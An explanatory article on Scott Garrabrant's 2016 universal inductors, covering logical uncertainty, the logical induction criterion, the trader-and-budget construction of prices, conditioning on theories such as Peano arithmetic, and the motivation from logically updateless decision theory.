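# Universal inductors: Scott Garrabrant's 2016 version of logical induction over infinite bit strings

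## What universal inductors are and what came before them

A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, such that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined it in a short forum post in autumn 2016. The definition restates logical induction, a theory that Garrabrant and four colleagues had published a few weeks earlier.

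### Uncertainty about logical facts

Most people would put the chance that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7 at about one in ten. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this is a strange thing to believe, because the digit is not random and a long enough calculation would determine it. Uncertainty about statements whose truth one could work out in principle, but has not yet worked out, is called logical uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about a coin tossed in another room, because no amount of thinking would reveal how the coin landed.

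Ordinary probability theory does not allow a probability of one in ten for the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to such a claim, φ. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies φ, since in logic a true statement follows from anything. So φ must be at least as probable as "1+1=2", which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives "not φ" probability 1, so φ has probability 0. Logicians call probabilities that obey all such laws coherent, and a coherent reasoner already knows every consequence of everything it knows.

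Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to relax the law so that it applies only after somebody has proved the implication. But this doesn't answer the original question of what the probabilities should be before then.

### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues answer by treating probabilities as prices in a market, and the definition takes a little vocabulary.

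The atoms of a logical language are its simplest sentences, those with no connectives. Connectives such as "and", "or" and "not" form longer sentences from atoms. A world assigns true or false to every atom, which determines the truth of every longer sentence. In a universal inductor, atom n means that bit n of an infinite string is 1, so a world is an infinite bit string.

A deductive process is a computable, growing list of proved sentences, D_1, D_2 and so on, where D_n contains the theorems available on day n. In the standard example in *Logical Induction*, D_n contains all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. Each new theorem rules out the worlds in which it is false. A universal inductor uses the empty deductive process, which contains no theorems and so never rules out a world.

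On day n the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%. The reasoner has to buy and sell at the listed prices.

A trader is a strategy for betting against those prices. It must run in polynomial time, so the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The amounts it buys and sells must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader might compare φ with "not not φ", which is true in exactly the same worlds. If φ is cheaper by δ, the trader buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of "not not φ", so a smaller price gap leads to a smaller trade.

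Without the continuity rule, the theory would fail. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader whose strategy could change abruptly with the price could buy the sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so it would trade at every price. A trader with a continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must have a price in between at which it does neither.

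A trader exploits the market if its possible profits have no upper bound while its possible losses stay bounded. On each day n, these profits and losses are calculated by valuing the trader's holdings in every world that D_n has not yet ruled out. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the sentence is still false in some of these worlds, and there the trader has lost 50 cents per share. Once the proof appears, every share is worth $1 in every remaining world, and each further day adds 50 cents of profit. The trader therefore exploits the market, since its worst loss is finite and its profits keep growing without limit.

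A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences φ and ψ where "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. This matters for universal inductors because their deductive process never confirms any sentence.

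A computable sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no trader exploits it. Such a sequence is called a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for every deductive process.

Yuan describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for the person who accepts it however things turn out, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea to defend the laws of probability. A reasoner with limited computing power cannot meet their standard, because a bookie who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can make a Dutch book. The new criterion requires the reasoner to withstand only bookies who compute efficiently and will not take on unlimited risk.

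### Two sentences that exclude each other

Let A be the claim that a certain program outputs 0, and B the claim that it outputs 1. At most one of them is true. Suppose the market prices each at 0.6. A trader who sells one share of each takes in $1.20 and will owe at most $1.

| World | Trader receives | Trader owes | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A true | $1.20 | $1 | +$0.20 |
| Only B true | $1.20 | $1 | +$0.20 |
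| Neither true | $1.20 | $0 | +$1.20 |
| Both true, until a proof rules this out | $1.20 | $2 | −$0.80 |

The last row is included because the deductive process may not yet have proved that A and B exclude each other. Until it does, an 80-cent loss has to be counted among the trader's possible outcomes. After that, the trader is ahead by at least 20 cents in every remaining world.

A single gain of 20 cents does not count as exploitation, so a logical inductor may make mistakes of this size. Setting all its prices on day 23 to zero would not stop it being a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days cannot yield unlimited profit. The criterion does rule out repeating the mistake forever. Suppose an efficient program can list an infinite sequence of such pairs, A_n and B_n, whose proofs of exclusion get longer and longer. A trader can sell one overpriced pair and wait for the proof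 before selling the next. It never has more than 80 cents at risk, and it gains at least 20 cents each time. The day-n prices of A_n and B_n in a logical inductor can therefore add up to $1.20 only finitely often, and the same holds for any fixed total above $1. After some day, the prices reflect the exclusion long before it is proved. The theorem puts no useful limit on how late that day comes.

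(A real trader would also have to obey the continuity rule, selling nothing when the two prices total $1 and a little more with every cent above that.)

### Two half-solutions

The criterion grew out of two older problems. Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates the first to 2014, when Garrabrant wanted an algorithm that would give the right probabilities to sentences whose truth looks random to any fast program. Garrabrant named this task the Benford test, after the law that describes how often numbers begin with a 1. The second problem was coherence in the limit, which requires that the probability of each sentence converge and that the limits be coherent. By spring 2015 Garrabrant had a clumsy algorithm for the first problem, and Abram Demski, a collaborator, already had an algorithm for the second.

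Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own, because an algorithm can meet it while giving a theorem any probability at all until the theorem is proved. Garrabrant therefore defined a stronger version at a MIRI summer programme in July 2015, calling it uniform coherence; it was later renamed inductive coherence. A couple of months later, Benya Fallenstein showed that a modified form of Demski's algorithm meets it. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues published the result in *Uniform Coherence* in April 2016.

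A footnote in *Logical Induction* restates the standard's three conditions. P_n(φ) is again the probability of φ on day n, and ⊥ is a contradiction.

1. P_n(⊥) tends to 0.
2. P_n(φ_n) converges whenever an efficient program can list the sentences φ_1, φ_2, … and each of them provably implies the next.
3. P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(χ_n) tends to 1 whenever an efficient program can list the triplets (φ_n, ψ_n, χ_n) and, for each triplet, one can prove that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

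The third condition is the most important. It applies to the triplets (φ_n, ⊥, ⊥) for any sequence of theorems φ_n that a fast program can list, however long their proofs, because exactly one member of each triplet is true. The probability of ⊥ tends to 0 by the first condition, so the probabilities of the theorems must tend to 1.

The second condition is useful for an endless list of sentences of which at most one can be true. Let ψ_n be the claim that one of the first n is true. Each ψ_n implies the next, so the probabilities P_n(ψ_n) converge. With the third condition, this forces the probability of the nth sentence towards 0. Coherence in the limit also follows, because a fast program can list the same sentence over and over.

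Fallenstein's algorithm builds a random theory. It draws computer programs at random, with short programs more likely, and treats the output of each as a list of claims. It adds these claims to the theory unless they contradict the axioms or the claims it has already accepted, in which case it discards the program. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the theory. On step n, the algorithm runs 2^n random programs for 2^n steps each and looks only for contradictions with proofs up to a matching length. These limits keep the procedure computable, though it takes an enormous amount of computation.

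The three conditions don't help with the far digit of π. In *Uniform Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues say they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent algorithm to give 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7. That number comes from the frequency of 7s among other digits, and no chain of implications or set of mutually exclusive sentences leads to it.

In the same month, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied frequencies using hardly any logic in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. Their learner watches the results of small computations and predicts larger ones, and it has to wait longer and longer to find out whether it was right. These delays make it hard to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. In their example, forecasters predict one fair coin toss once, a second ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on, and see each result only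 after making all their predictions about that toss. The best prediction is always 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 each time. A forecaster who is always certain of heads has an error of either 0 or 1. But the latest toss accounts for more than nine tenths of all predictions so far, so whenever it lands heads, this forecaster's average error drops to at most 0.1, below the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The next tails reverses the ranking, and the two forecasters keep swapping places forever.

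Their remedy, an algorithm named EvOp, compares forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that the result of one is known before the next is made. The gambler then gets only one bet per coin and loses the advantage. If a forecaster in EvOp's pool makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, EvOp's predictions converge to them there. Without such a forecaster, EvOp has no such guarantee, and the three authors call their limits on how long convergence takes "very, very weak".

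On 21 April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented the two papers together. MIRI now had one method for getting a reasoner to respect logical relationships and another for getting it to respect frequencies, but neither method did both. The technique for one problem did not seem to help with the other, and MIRI ended the announcement by asking whether a single algorithm could do both.

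### One condition for both

By Garrabrant's account, the answer came two months earlier, in February 2016. While walking to work, he noticed that the Benford test and coherence in the limit are special cases of one property: no gambler who sees the prices each day, bets at will and starts with finite wealth can reach infinite returns. One type of gambler beats a market that gets frequencies wrong, and another beats a market whose prices do not become coherent. Jessica Taylor suggested restricting the gamblers to continuous strategies. That same day they showed that a market can prevent all such gamblers from reaching infinite returns, and that any market that does so has both properties. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* adds that the group spent the next six months cleaning up the theory and for much of that time was unsure whether to make it public. That would explain why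 MIRI still presented the combination as an open problem in April.

The *Logical Induction* paper followed in September and made the earlier standard redundant. Each of the three conditions can be proved by describing a trader who would profit if it failed, or by a short argument from results about traders. For the first, a trader who sells ⊥ collects its price and never owes anything, so that price has to fall to 0. For the third, the trade in A and B is extended to three sentences. A trader sells all three when their prices add up to more than $1, buys all three when they add up to less, and waits for the proof that exactly one is true.

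The second condition follows in two steps. A logical inductor's probabilities are coherent in the limit, so if each φ_n implies the next, their limiting probabilities never fall as n grows. Since these probabilities are at most 1, they converge to some number p. By Garrabrant and colleagues' affine coherence theorem, the price of φ_n on day n ends up between the lower and upper limits of those limiting probabilities. Both limits equal p, so the day-n prices also converge to p.

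Logical induction also supplies what inductive coherence lacked. Suppose no efficient method, even one that looks at the market's own prices, can pick out a set of far digits of π in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the day-n price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" tends to 10%. If it kept returning to 15%, say, a trader could profit on average by repeatedly selling those shares. *Logical Induction* also deals with the coins that defeated simple scoring, in the form of ever larger blocks of sentences that all depend on the same digit of π. It handles them by considering only bets that spread out over time, an idea taken from EvOp and the earlier work on delays. Inductive coherence itself appears mainly in a footnote, which describes the new criterion as "a much stronger notion".

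Universal inductors came after all of this. Garrabrant's post builds on the published paper and is written for readers who know it. MIRI's October newsletter (2016) lists the post among the new items on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, and MIRI's blog (2016) dates that newsletter to 9 October. The post therefore appeared between 12 September, the date of the paper, and 9 October 2016. Uniform coherence was the precursor of logical induction, though its similar name can make it sound like part of the same early idea as universal inductors. A universal inductor is a logical inductor in a different form, which Garrabrant hoped would be more convenient for work on decision theory.

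## Defining and building a universal inductor

Garrabrant's formal definition sets two conditions on the sequence of distributions P_1, P_2, and so on.

1. A program can compute P_n(σ) from n and σ. Here σ is any prefix, such as 101, and P_n(σ) is the probability on day n that the infinite string begins with σ.
2. The probabilities that the P_n give to sentences about the bits must form a logical inductor over the empty deductive process.

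The second condition implies the first. A logical inductor's prices are computable by definition, and P_n(101) is the price of the sentence "bit 1 is a 1, bit 2 is a 0 and bit 3 is a 1". Garrabrant states the first condition separately for emphasis. The prefix probabilities also determine every other price, because each sentence involves only finitely many bits. For example, the price of "bits 1 and 2 differ" is P_n(01) + P_n(10).

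The bits don't have to mean anything. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that logical induction needs only atoms that can be true or false, ways of combining them, and a deductive process. They suggest the bits of a webcam image as one choice of atoms.

"Logical Induction" constructs a different kind of inductor. On each day, it consists of a finite list of sentences with prices, and every sentence off the list has a price of 0. A sentence and its negation can therefore both have a price of 0, although one of them must be true. Prices on the list can also be inconsistent. For example, "A and B" can have a higher price than A on a given day. These inconsistencies disappear only in the limit, where the prices form a probability distribution over worlds.

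A universal inductor's prices on each day n form a probability distribution, P_n. "A and B" therefore never costs more than A, and "bit m is a 1 or a 0" costs $1 for every m. There are infinitely many sentences of the second kind, so a finite list of prices can't be a universal inductor. Consistent prices also keep conditional probabilities from exceeding 1, because the probability of A given B is P_n(A and B) divided by P_n(B).

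Garrabrant wrote in 2016 that universal inductors can be proved to exist with a construction similar to the one in the paper, but he did not give that construction. Most of the paper's construction carries over, and only the step that sets each day's prices needs replacing.

### One trader in place of all of them

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so Garrabrant and colleagues first merge them into one, called TradingFirm. They list every pair of a computer program and a polynomial, and each pair defines a trader. On day n, TradingFirm runs a trader's program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, the trader makes no trades that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list. The kth trader joins on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.

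Adding up all their trades would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited profits. A routine called Budgeter therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy trades like the original until a trade could push its losses past its budget in some world. It shrinks that trade to fit, then stops trading for good. Suppose a copy with a $1 budget has lost 60 cents in a certain world, and today's trade could lose another 80 cents there. It has only 40 cents left, so it makes half the trade. In a universal inductor, every infinite bit string remains possible forever, so the budget has to hold in all of them.

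TradingFirm adds up all the copies, weighting the copy of trader k with budget $b by 2^−(k+b). After weighting, this copy can lose at most b × 2^−(k+b) dollars. These amounts add up to $2 over all k and b, so TradingFirm can never lose more than $2 in total.

Suppose some efficient trader exploits the market. Its losses are bounded, so a copy with a large enough budget makes the same trades and the same unlimited profit. TradingFirm receives a fixed fraction of that profit, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2, so TradingFirm exploits the market too. It is therefore enough to find prices that TradingFirm cannot exploit, because no efficient trader can exploit them either.

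(The infinitely many budgets are no obstacle to computing this. On any day one can calculate a limit on what a trader could have lost so far. All copies with budgets above that limit act alike, and TradingFirm can treat them as one.)

### Setting the day's prices

TradingFirm's strategy on day n is a finite formula, so it involves finitely many sentences, including both those it trades and those whose prices it only looks up. Let f(n) be the position of the furthest bit that has appeared in any of these sentences through day n. Only the probabilities of the strings of length f(n) can affect that day's trades.

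If f(n) is 2, there are four such strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their probabilities are four numbers that add up to 1. All the possible choices form a tetrahedron with one string at each corner. For larger f(n), the shape is a simplex, the equivalent of a tetrahedron in 2^f(n) − 1 dimensions.

Every bit after the first f(n) gets probability 1/2, independently of the others. A string of length f(n) + 3, for example, has one eighth the probability of its first f(n) bits. One point in the simplex therefore determines a complete distribution on infinite strings. A bit that no trader has mentioned starts at probability 1/2, whereas the paper's inductor assigns a sentence probability 0 until it processes that sentence.

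The remaining task is to choose the point. Each point x gives a price for every relevant sentence, and these prices determine TradingFirm's orders. For each string s, let t_s be the amount that the orders pay out if the infinite string begins with s, before subtracting what they cost. For example, an order for three shares of "bit 1 is a 1" adds 3 to t_s for every s that starts with a 1. Each x can then be moved in two steps. The first adds the vector t of these amounts to x, which raises the probability of the strings that TradingFirm is betting on. The result usually lies outside the simplex, so the second step goes to the nearest point inside it or on its boundary.

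Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that any continuous map from a simplex to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The move is continuous because prices vary continuously with x, orders vary continuously with prices, and the nearest point varies continuously too. The middle step uses the continuity rule for traders. (The theorem dates from 1911. Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, give a computer-checked proof that starts from finite approximations and then takes a limit.)

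At a fixed point, TradingFirm cannot gain in any world. To see why, note that going to the nearest point of the simplex amounts to subtracting the same number c from every coordinate and replacing any negative results with 0. So at a fixed point, every string s satisfies

x_s = max(0, x_s + t_s − c).

t_s must equal c if x_s is above 0, and is at most c if x_s is 0. At today's prices, TradingFirm's orders cost their average payout, with each string weighted by its probability. Strings with probability 0 don't affect that average, and the payout is c for all the others, so the orders cost exactly c. TradingFirm therefore pays c and gets back at most c, whichever string is true.

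Inside the simplex, every string has a positive probability, so TradingFirm's orders pay c dollars in every world. They also cost c dollars, so they aren't a bet. On the boundary, TradingFirm may have a real bet, but only against strings whose probability is already 0. In that case, it sells shares in those strings for nothing and owes money if one of them comes true.

### A market on two bits

Let b1 mean "bit 1 is a 1" and b2 mean "bit 2 is a 1". Suppose TradingFirm's strategy consists of two traders' orders. One trader buys 0.6 − P(b1) shares of b1, and the other buys 0.5 − P(b1 and b2) shares of "b1 and b2". A negative number means selling.

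If all four strings start at 25%, then a share of b1 costs 50 cents and a share of "b1 and b2" costs 25 cents. The first trader buys 0.1 shares of b1, and the second buys 0.25 shares of "b1 and b2". Both traders' shares pay out on 11, and only the first trader's pay out on 10.

| String | Starting probability | Payout of the orders | Sum | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.4875 |
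| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1375 |
| 00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1375 |

The sums add up to 1.45, so the last step subtracts 0.1125 from each. The starting point was not a fixed point. The new point isn't one either, because b1 now costs 72.5 cents and the first trader would sell at that price.

Both traders stop trading when b1 costs 60 cents and "b1 and b2" costs 50 cents. String 11 must then have probability 0.5 and string 10 must have 0.1. Any split of the remaining 0.4 between 01 and 00, such as 0.1 and 0.3, clears the market, because neither trader bets on bit 2 when bit 1 is 0. The construction can use any of these distributions, so it doesn't lead to a unique universal inductor.

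Now a third trader joins and buys one share of b1 every day at any price. The first trader sells only 0.4 shares even at a price of $1, so demand exceeds supply at every price and P(b1) rises to 1. The second trader still keeps the probability of 11 at 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for 10 and nothing for the other two strings. Together, the three traders buy 0.6 shares of b1 for 60 cents, which they get back if b1 is true and lose if it is false.

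The first trader, however, cannot lose. Selling 0.4 shares at $1 each gains it 40 cents if b1 is false, and it breaks even if b1 is true. Repeated every day, this would be exploitation at the third trader's expense.

The budgets prevent it. At a price of $1, the third trader's $1 copy runs out of money after one day in the worlds where b1 is false, the $2 copy runs out after two days, and so on. If the copies have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they buy one share between them on the first day, half a share on the second and a quarter on the third. If the first two traders keep trading at full size, the price drops to 85 cents on the third day, because the first trader is willing to sell a quarter of a share at that price. It then falls towards 60 cents as the remaining copies run out of money.

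### Finding the prices by search

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding it. Repeating the move doesn't always work. For example, suppose there is a single bit and a single trader, who buys 4 × (0.5 − P(b1)) shares of b1. If P(b1) starts at 0.3, it moves to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and never reaches the fixed point at 0.5.

Requiring an exact fixed point is also too strict. Some computable continuous maps from a square to itself have no computable fixed point. TradingFirm's formulas avoid this problem because they use only basic arithmetic and maximums, but their fixed points can still be irrational. For example, a trader who buys 0.5 − P(b1)² shares of b1 stops trading only at a price of √0.5, or 0.7071…, but the definition of a logical inductor requires rational prices.

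Garrabrant and colleagues deal with both problems by allowing a small error. On day n, their price-setting routine, MarketMaker, goes through all possible lists of fractional prices in a fixed order and takes the first one at which TradingFirm's trades for the day gain at most 2^−n dollars in every world. For the trader who stops at √0.5, a price of 0.7 leaves a possible gain of 0.3 cents, which is within the limit up to day 8. A price of 0.707 is within the limit up to day 14. The permitted gains for all days add up to $1, so TradingFirm never gains more than $1 in total. It therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

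The same search works for universal inductors if the candidates are distributions on strings of length f(n) with rational probabilities. TradingFirm's gain on each string varies continuously with the distribution, and at a fixed point the gain is at most 0 on every string. Every distribution close enough to the fixed point therefore passes the test. Some of these distributions have rational probabilities, even if the fixed point is on the boundary, so the search always ends. Each test is also a finite calculation, since it checks 2^f(n) strings using exact rational arithmetic.

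The bits after f(n) are not a problem because none of today's trades depends on them. If a trader later looks up today's price for a sentence about one of these bits, the 50% rule gives the price.

In the paper, MarketMaker searches a different space. It prices each traded sentence separately, so its candidates fill a cube with one dimension per sentence. It also tests them against every way of calling those sentences true or false, including the impossible case in which A is true and "not not A" is false. This case doesn't arise with distributions on strings, because the two sentences hold for exactly the same strings and therefore always have the same price.

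An appendix to *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) adapts logical induction to forecasting infinite sequences of observations from spaces much more general than {0, 1}. It proves that for any countable collection of gamblers, there is a forecaster against which none of them can turn a finite budget into an infinite profit. Efficient traders form a countable collection, since TradingFirm can list them, but a universal inductor must also be computable, which is why it needs the search. Defensive forecasting, an older approach, uses similar ideas, but its forecast is a single probability for the next bit.

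### Computing cost

The number of strings doubles with every extra bit, so there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits and over a trillion of 40. The search covers far more possibilities than this, because it runs through distributions on the strings. If every probability is a whole percentage, there are 176,851 distributions on the four strings of two bits, and about 26 billion on the eight strings of three bits. Whole percentages soon become too coarse as the permitted error shrinks.

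Leaving out bits that no trader has mentioned could save some work. If the only trades concern bit 1,000, a distribution on that one bit is enough, and the 999 bits before it can stay at 50%. But the number of strings still doubles with each bit that traders mention.

The original inductor needs almost as much computation, since with m traded sentences MarketMaker may have to test each candidate against 2^m combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They call their account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They suggest trying a more modest version with a narrow subject, very fast traders, and a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. They wrote that whether this would learn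 logical patterns well was an open empirical question.

The polynomial time limit on traders is a choice, and a universal inductor already contains versions of itself that slower, more powerful traders can't exploit. The forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* gets these by keeping only the distributions for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2^n). No exponential-time trader can exploit this shorter sequence. If one could, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the full sequence by copying its trades on those days and doing nothing on the rest. The polynomial-time trader would have enough time because the days kept are so far apart that a polynomial in 2^(2^n) eventually exceeds any exponential running time in n.

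The converse fails because a sequence can withstand exponential-time traders on the selected days while its prices on the days between never converge. The stronger inductor also takes much more computation, since computing its fifth distribution requires running the original up to day 4,294,967,296.

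## Using one universal inductor to reason about any theory

A universal inductor assigns probabilities to sentences about bits that have no inherent meaning, and it receives no theorems. To get probabilities for the sentences of Peano arithmetic or any other theory, one gives the bits a meaning and then conditions on what the theory proves.

1. Match each atom of the theory's language to a bit, using a rule that a program can compute quickly. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is a single atom, because "every" governs the whole sentence and is not a connective.
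2. On day n, join all the theorems in D_n with "and" to make one long sentence, ψ_n.
3. Give each sentence φ the probability P_n(φ and ψ_n) / P_n(ψ_n).

The division discards every bit string in which a theorem in D_n is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. P_n alone is consistent only about logical connectives. For example, it need not treat "every number is less than its successor" as implying "7 is less than its successor". But that implication is a theorem, so D_n contains it from some day on, and conditioning then removes the strings that violate it.

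The two-bit market from the last section can end the day with probabilities of 0.5 for 11, 0.1 for 10, 0.1 for 01 and 0.3 for 00. The probability of b2 then depends on which theory is assumed.

| What the theory proves | Strings left | Probability of b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11, 10, 01, 00 | 0.60 |
| b1 | 11, 10 | 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 |
| Not b1 | 01, 00 | 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 |
| b1 implies b2 | 11, 01, 00 | 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 |

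If the theory in the last row later proves b1 too, only 11 is left. Then b2 has probability 1, even if D_n doesn't list b2 yet.

The 25% is the least reliable of these numbers because no trader had bet on how the 0.4 was divided between 01 and 00. An even split would have given 50%. Other traders can correct such a number over time by betting on the conditional probability.

### Why the result is a logical inductor

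Suppose a trader wants to buy b2 at its conditional price of 83 cents, given b1. It buys one share of "b1 and b2" for 50 cents and sells five sixths of a share of b1, also for 50 cents, so the bet costs nothing up front. If b1 is false, both shares are worthless. If b1 and b2 are both true, the trader receives $1 and owes 83 cents. If only b1 is true, it receives nothing and owes 83 cents. This is the same as buying b2 for 83 cents, except that the purchase is cancelled if b1 is false.

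Garrabrant and colleagues use bets of this kind to prove that conditioning a logical inductor on further theorems produces another logical inductor, relative to the longer list of theorems. If some trader could exploit the conditional prices, a second trader could copy it by replacing each trade with the matching conditional bet at the original prices. In worlds where all the theorems so far are true, the copy earns as much as the first trader, so its possible profits have no upper bound.

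The copy's losses must be bounded even in worlds where a theorem is false, because a universal inductor never rules those worlds out. Suppose the first false theorem in some world appears on day 100. Through day 99, this world was still possible for the first trader too, and its losses there were bounded. From day 100 on, the condition is false in this world, so every new bet is called off and the copy loses nothing more. The copy's losses therefore stay bounded in every world, and it exploits the universal inductor, which is impossible.

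For the inductors in the original paper, the proof has to handle inconsistent prices. "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents on a day when ψ costs 1 cent, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 100% and have the copy stop buying when the cap applies. A universal inductor doesn't need the cap because its prices are consistent every day.

The copy has to write out ψ_n in polynomial time, so the theorem covers only deductive processes that run in polynomial time. The standard list for Peano arithmetic, which contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters, grows too fast. An easy fix is to use a program that searches for proofs and reports on day n whatever it has found in n steps. It still finds every theorem eventually.

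The name "universal" comes from this theorem. The paper's own construction uses the deductive process from the first day, because the traders' budgets depend on which worlds remain possible, so the computation must restart for each new theory. With a universal inductor, P_n can be computed once and then conditioned separately on each theory, such as Peano arithmetic or the standard set theory ZFC. This works even for theories that contradict each other, such as ZFC with the continuum hypothesis and ZFC with its negation.

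Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s, also assigns probabilities to bit strings, by mixing the outputs of all programs with more weight on short ones. But Garrabrant and colleagues explain that it can't be used in this way. As the condition includes more axioms of Peano arithmetic, its probability in Solomonoff's mixture tends to 0, and the ratios may then become badly behaved. If the probability stayed above some positive number, a program drawing random bits from the mixture would have a positive chance of producing a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is known to be impossible. In a universal inductor, by contrast, the limiting probability of ψ_n stays above some ε > 0 for any consistent theory whose theorems a program can list.

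### Days on which the theorems cost nothing

We can infer little about any particular day from the limit. In the last section, a third trader pushed the price of b1 to $1, which left 01 and 00 with probability 0. On that day, conditioning on a theory that refutes b1 would require dividing 0 by 0.

In this case, Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional probability of every sentence as 1. Both φ and "not φ" then get probability 1, so the day's conditional prices are useless. The convention mirrors the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

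A consistent theory has only finitely many such days. The paper's theorem on preemptive learning implies that if the limiting probability of ψ_n stays above ε, then the price of ψ_n on day n is below ε/2 for only finitely many n.

Finitely many bad days do not matter, because the paper's Theorem 4.6.1 states that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. The proof must handle the fact that a trader's later orders can depend on prices from the days that differ. Garrabrant and colleagues give a copy of the trader "false reports" of those prices, so that it behaves as it would have in the other market. In the case of conditioning, the copy can skip the bad days and use $1 whenever the original looks up a conditional price from one of them. Skipping those trades changes the total by only a limited amount, so if the original trader's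 profits are unlimited, the copy's are too.

The price-setting search can also avoid zero probabilities. It accepts any distribution close enough to a fixed point, and some of these give every string a positive probability. If it searches only those, the ratio is defined for every theory that hasn't yet proved a contradiction. The condition may still have a tiny probability for a long time, and the proof doesn't limit how late the last bad day can be.

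### Stronger inductors and other meanings of "universal"

If we keep only days 2^(2^n), as in the last section, and condition each of those days' distributions on the theorems available that day, we get a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic that exponential-time traders can't exploit.

Abram Demski has argued that the logical induction paper should have required a single method that takes any deductive process as input and satisfies the logical induction criterion for all of them. The paper's criterion concerns one deductive process at a time, so someone who knows in advance what that process will prove can tailor prices to it. A universal inductor with the conditioning rule meets Demski's requirement for every deductive process that runs in polynomial time.

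Demski has also described a looser criterion, which even prices that never change can satisfy for a particular deductive process. As Demski recalls, an unpublished proof, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, shows that any method satisfying the looser criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original one.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines a "reflective universal inductor" (RUI), which is different from a universal inductor. Like Solomonoff's method, an RUI is a weighted mixture of programs, but these programs can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. It has no traders or deductive process, and the paper calls it an inductor because it predicts the future from past observations. Both constructions have to handle circularity. The oracle's answers and the mixture depend on each other, much as prices and traders'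 orders do in a universal inductor. The RUI handles this by allowing the oracle to answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the query, while a universal inductor relies on traders whose orders vary continuously.

### Choosing as if before learning the theorems

Garrabrant wanted universal inductors for a logically updateless decision theory. The usual example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but once you have seen tails, paying just costs you $100.

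An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, pays anyway. It uses the probabilities it had before observing anything to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation.

The logical version replaces the coin with a digit of π, and the predictor asks for money if the digit is even. An agent that has calculated that the digit is even can see no possible world in which it is odd. To be logically updateless, the agent has to choose its policy as if it hadn't learned the digit. An ordinary logical inductor has no obvious state to go back to, because theorems influence its prices from the start. A universal inductor takes in theorems only through conditioning, so the unconditioned P_n looks like the prior that such an agent needs.

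Garrabrant describes an agent of this kind in *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*. One part lists theorems, and the other considers policies that turn any possible list into an action. For each policy, the second part calculates the average utility of the worlds in which it would choose that policy, weighted by the unconditioned P_n. It then applies the policy with the highest average to the actual list.

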